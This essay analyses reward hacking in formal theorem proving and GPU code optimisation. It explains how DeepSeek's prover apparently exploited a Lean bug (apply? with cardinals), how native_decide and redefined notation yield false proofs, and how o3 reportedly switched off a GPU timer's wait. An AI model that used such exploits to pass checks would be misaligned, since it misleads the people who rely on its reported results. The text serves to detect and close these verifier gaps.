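Someone writing a Lean proof by hand can mark a gap with the word `sorry`, and Lean then warns that the theorem is incomplete. The command `apply?` also leaves a gap if it finds nothing that finishes the step. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, in which this warning could disappear. The explanation comes from Thomas Zhu, another participant in the thread, and from Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*:

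1. When `apply?` failed to finish the step, it filled the gap with an internal placeholder but reported no error.
2. Lean normally inserts this kind of placeholder only after reporting an error, so it suppressed the messages that followed.
3. Lean sorts its types into levels, and the detour through cardinals left one of these levels undetermined. This was a real error, and Lean abandoned the theorem before passing it to the kernel.
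4. Lean did not print that error because of step 2, and it never reached the point at which it warns about gaps.

The kernel never received a false proof. DeepSeek's checker probably relied on Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, who worked on both versions of the prover, said the previous version did and the new one should use the same mechanism. If so, the checker treated a lack of reported problems as evidence of a proof. A safer checker confirms that a theorem with the right name and statement exists and that the kernel has accepted it.

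The exploit needed both `apply?` and cardinals. When participants used `apply?` alone on a plainly false statement in the same version of Lean, it still triggered the warning. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind because the small model had introduced cardinals for no mathematical reason.

GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage, so it would have strongly reinforced this combination on problems where few other proofs passed. Counting these proofs at checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the habit came from that training.

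The exploit may also have entered the training data earlier. The pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, a proof checker, inferred that the larger model had written the faulty miniF2F proof. The revised paper had lowered that model's score on one group of validation problems from 18 out of 18 to 17. But according to the April paper, 220 of the 222 validation results came from an earlier stage, in which a 7B prover filled in the steps of proofs that another model had outlined. The other two came later, on problems outside the group whose score changed. The small prover is therefore at least as likely as the larger model to have written the faulty proof. DeepSeek added successful proofs from this earlier stage to the data for the next round of fine-tuning, so later models could have learned the exploit from a faulty one.

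### The checks that exposed the bug

Participants tried several checks on the faulty miniF2F proof. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarised how the first four checks below fare against the bug in Lean 4.9.0. SafeVerify's developer reported the fifth result in Jiang's thread:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the file | No error and no warning about a gap |
| Use lean4checker to send the compiled theorems through the kernel again | No error, because the file contained no such theorem |
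| Ask Lean which axioms the theorem depends on | Error, because the theorem does not exist |
| Compare the file with the required statement, using a program for marking students' homework | Rejected, because the theorem is missing |
| Compare the file with the required statement, using SafeVerify | Rejected, because the theorem is missing |

Rute describes the second check as generally the gold standard, but it would have missed this bug on its own. The third can fail too. While investigating, Zhu found a separate fault in Lean 4.19.0, which reported that a "proof" of a false statement depended on no axioms, although it did print an error when compiling the file. Catching both faults therefore requires both compiling the file and checking which axioms the proof uses.

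Participants in the thread traced the original bug to version 4.12.0 and earlier, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that it lasted until version 4.20.0. Engineers can test the checker itself instead of relying on either account. One participant reduced the exploit to a few lines that "prove" that any whole number is less than or equal to any other. If a checker accepts these lines, it isn't ready to supply rewards.

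SafeVerify takes two files, one with the required theorem and a gap in place of its proof, and one with the model's submission. It rechecks the compiled submission with Lean's kernel, then confirms that the submission contains the required theorem, stated identically, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Comparing the statements also guards against redefined notation. David Xu, a participant in the thread, wrote a file that redefined the square root symbol so that √x meant x. Lean then accepted a proof that √2 = 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because its theorem was no longer the required one.

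SafeVerify accepted all but one of the 439 proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F. The exception was the known faulty proof, which belonged to the validation half, so the 88.9% score on the test half is unaffected. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, then ran SafeVerify on the 49 proofs DeepSeek had submitted, and all passed.

SafeVerify's developer advised laboratories to use the safest available checking during training, not just afterwards. This takes more computing time, but a team can run the strict check only on proofs that a faster check accepts. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 proofs in each training iteration. If a tenth of them passed the fast check, the strict one would run on about 820. *Magenta* (2026), a system for writing proofs, includes SafeVerify's verdict in its loop and separates mathematical failures from code failures.

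Other researchers have got false proofs past Lean's ordinary display in a different way. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a very short file that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a checked proof of the theorem. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or by running compiled code. For a request to extract one byte from a text at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Combining the two results gives a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

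The file used `native_decide`, a command that lets a proof rely on compiled code, so this wasn't a fault in the kernel either. The command adds an axiom, so listing the axioms the theorem depends on exposes the trick. SafeVerify rejects every proof that uses the command, including an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. A designer who wants proofs by heavy computation has to weigh that loss against the extra safety.

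### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Tsoukalas read the 49 proofs alongside the original problems and found that two of the Lean statements contained small mistakes that made them much easier than intended. After he corrected them, the larger model's score became 47 out of 657. SafeVerify could not have found these mistakes because it compares a submission with the required Lean statement, which was itself wrong.

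A designer therefore has to check the proof and the translation separately. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined translations of about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a computer-checked certificate of an error. These counts include copies of the same problem in different versions, and many of the other warnings may be harmless.

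Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic. One problem asks how two sets are related. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, …}, and N contains all of these and the number 1, so M is a subset of N. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so for b = 2, Lean computes 4 − 8 as 0 and gets 5 instead of 1. In the Lean version, N is {5, 10, 17, …}, which doesn't contain 2, so the statement to be proved is false.

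A statement like this lowers scores because no model can prove it without cheating. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems that two provers had always failed. DeepSeek's small model then solved three of them, and the other prover solved two. Statements that are easier than intended raise scores, so the two kinds of defect can partly cancel out in a benchmark's total.

A translation can also contain hypotheses that contradict each other, which makes every conclusion provable. One CombiBench problem concerns an endless word whose shortest period is N letters. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by saying that no number smaller than N is a period, but it did not exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period and the hypothesis is never true. According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek's revised paper includes this problem as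 one where the model exploited the inconsistency.

A model that finds such contradictions can help the people who write the problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the translation until the trivial proof appeared. A team can look for these defects before training by having a prover try to derive a contradiction from each problem's hypotheses and try to disprove each statement. Rute recommends searching for both kinds of defect and notes that DeepSeek's first prover paper had already described an approach.

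### Applying the decision table

For a prover, the verifier-intent statement could define the wanted property as a complete proof of the original problem, using only the standard axioms, and leave length and style free. The PutnamBench proofs earned no reward themselves, because DeepSeek produced them in an evaluation. The verdicts below are for the same kinds of proof in a training run:

| Kind of proof | Does it have the intended property? | Verdict |
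|---|---|---|
| A gap hidden by `apply?` and cardinals | No, because nothing is proved | Exploitation if training makes it more common |
| A proof from contradictory hypotheses | No, although the formal theorem is valid | Exploitation if training makes it more common |
| An ordinary proof of a statement that is too easy | No, although the formal theorem is valid | Accepted error |
| A valid but repetitive proof | Yes | Legitimate strategy, with benign drift in style |
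| A valid proof of a correct statement | Yes | Legitimate strategy |

The second and third rows differ in what the policy learns. Searching for contradictory hypotheses works only on defective problems, so a policy that does this increasingly often is learning to exploit them. An ordinary proof of an easy statement uses methods that also work on other problems, so the designer should correct the statement but doesn't need to train the policy out of using those methods.

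The fourth row describes a proof that Ren and colleagues printed for a 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The task is to find all whole numbers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The Lean proof alone fills about ten pages. In one case, it states that p = 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, then repeats these facts several times under new labels. The mathematician Floris van Doorn joked in the thread that the model had certainly learned to break proofs into small steps, but he called the proofs impressive.

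The reward may explain some of these steps. Early in training, DeepSeek penalised proofs that left out any intermediate claim in the model's own plan. This gave the policy a reason to write many small claims, though not to repeat them. The repetition is harmless if the designer only needs a valid proof. A designer who wants proofs that people can maintain in a shared library should say so in the statement, and the repetition would then be harmful drift.

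The last row covers the 47 PutnamBench proofs that remained after the corrections. Earlier provers of about seven billion parameters had solved at most eight problems on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark. Tsoukalas called the result a "step change" after running the proofs through SafeVerify and comparing them with the original problems. The false discovery and the real progress came from the same training method, so accepting or rejecting all of the model's unusual proofs would have been equally mistaken.

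### Faster programs for graphics processors

In code optimisation, the designer usually gives the policy a slow reference program and rewards it for writing a faster one whose outputs match within some tolerance. The verifier has no equivalent of Lean's kernel and depends on measurements of correctness and running time, either of which can be wrong.

Suppose the reference program doubles every number in a list of one billion, then adds 1 to each in a second pass. Each number takes four bytes, so each pass reads 4 gigabytes from memory and writes 4 gigabytes back, for a total of 16 gigabytes. If the processor can move 2,000 gigabytes per second, this takes at least 8 milliseconds. A better program does both operations in one pass, which moves 8 gigabytes and takes at least 4 milliseconds. This speed-up is legitimate because it comes from moving half as much data.

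If the policy submits a program that appears to run in 0.04 milliseconds, the program would have to move 200,000 gigabytes per second to do the work in that time. That is a hundred times what the processor can do, so either the timer is wrong or the program isn't doing the work.

The timer is a common weak point because a GPU works separately from the main program. The main program hands over a task and continues at once, so a correct timer has to wait for the GPU to finish. If the submitted code can switch off this wait, as o3's did in METR's tests, the timer measures only the time taken to hand over the task. Running the submission in a separate process, with a timer it can't reach and no reference answer in memory, prevents this and stops the submission from copying the answer.

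The task itself can also be defective. Suppose a task multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest entry in each row, and then subtracts the row's average from it. With only one entry left in the row, the average equals that entry, so the result is always zero. A program that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is genuinely faster and correct on every possible input, so hidden tests will never reject it.

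This is the programming equivalent of a wrongly translated theorem. If the designer wanted fast matrix multiplication, the program that outputs zeros doesn't provide it, even though it computes the specified function perfectly. A compiler engineer might want exactly this simplification and consider it legitimate. The designer can find such tasks before training by running each reference program on several random inputs and checking whether the output stays the same.

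Outputs that change too little cause a similar problem. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so if the tolerance is 0.01, a program that always returns 0.5 passes. A different test does help here, because numbers drawn from 0 to 2 average about 1 and the program still returns 0.5.

Lower precision is harder to classify. A program that stores numbers in two bytes instead of four moves half as much data and may stay within the tolerance. Whether this is good engineering or an exploit depends on the accuracy the designer needs, which the tolerance may not reflect. The verifier-intent statement should give the required precision separately.

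### Judging an unfamiliar method

The first step is to explain why the method works, and a reviewer can often begin by listing the facts it uses. The matrix proof didn't use orthogonality, although the result depends on it. In the circle problem, the answer depends on the constant 113, so a derivation that never uses the constant can't be sound. For a fast program, the explanation should account for both why it is faster and by how much.

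If nobody can explain why a method works, that is a reason to test it further rather than reject it. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, reprints David Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professional players now study. Players could see that the moves won games before they understood them, and the rules of Go define a win unambiguously. When the verifier is less reliable, a method that nobody can explain needs stronger evidence from the remaining steps.

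The second step is to close the suspected gap and run the same solution again. When participants replaced `apply?` with an explicit `sorry`, Lean printed the errors it had previously suppressed. This took one edit and no training. The policy should then retry the problem with the gap closed, because it may be able to find a legitimate solution.

Closing the gap in the verifier is better than banning the feature that revealed it. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, which is sensible because the command has no place in a finished proof. But a policy could still find another command with the same effect. Requiring the theorem to exist in the compiled file blocks all such routes.

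The third step is to verify the solution with a check that shares as little as possible with the first one. A different version of Lean would have exposed the cardinal trick, but only a reader who compared the Lean statements with the original problems could have found the two mistranslations. Trail of Bits also calls for more work on alternative kernels, which would guard against a fault in Lean's kernel. Other groups' published results need the same treatment if they serve as a baseline. *Prover Agent* (2025) re-ran a rival prover to avoid a checking bug, and took DeepSeek's scores from the revised paper.

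The last step is to try the method on new problems. For a theorem prover, these should include some false statements, because an accepted proof of a false statement is always an error, while a reviewer may be unsure whether the policy proved a true one or exploited something. An engineer could take 100 true statements, change each so that a counterexample exists, and count how many "proofs" the training verifier accepts. The cardinal trick would probably have shown up as soon as the small model tried such problems.

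Other methods should be tested on new problems where the supposed insight ought to help. If the policy has found a faster way to combine two passes over a list, that method should also be faster for other pairs of operations and other list lengths. If it fails on all 30 of 30 suitable problems, its true success rate on such problems is probably below 10%, and the original success needs another explanation. If an independent check confirms that it succeeds on most of them, the designer can treat it as a legitimate strategy even before anyone fully understands it.
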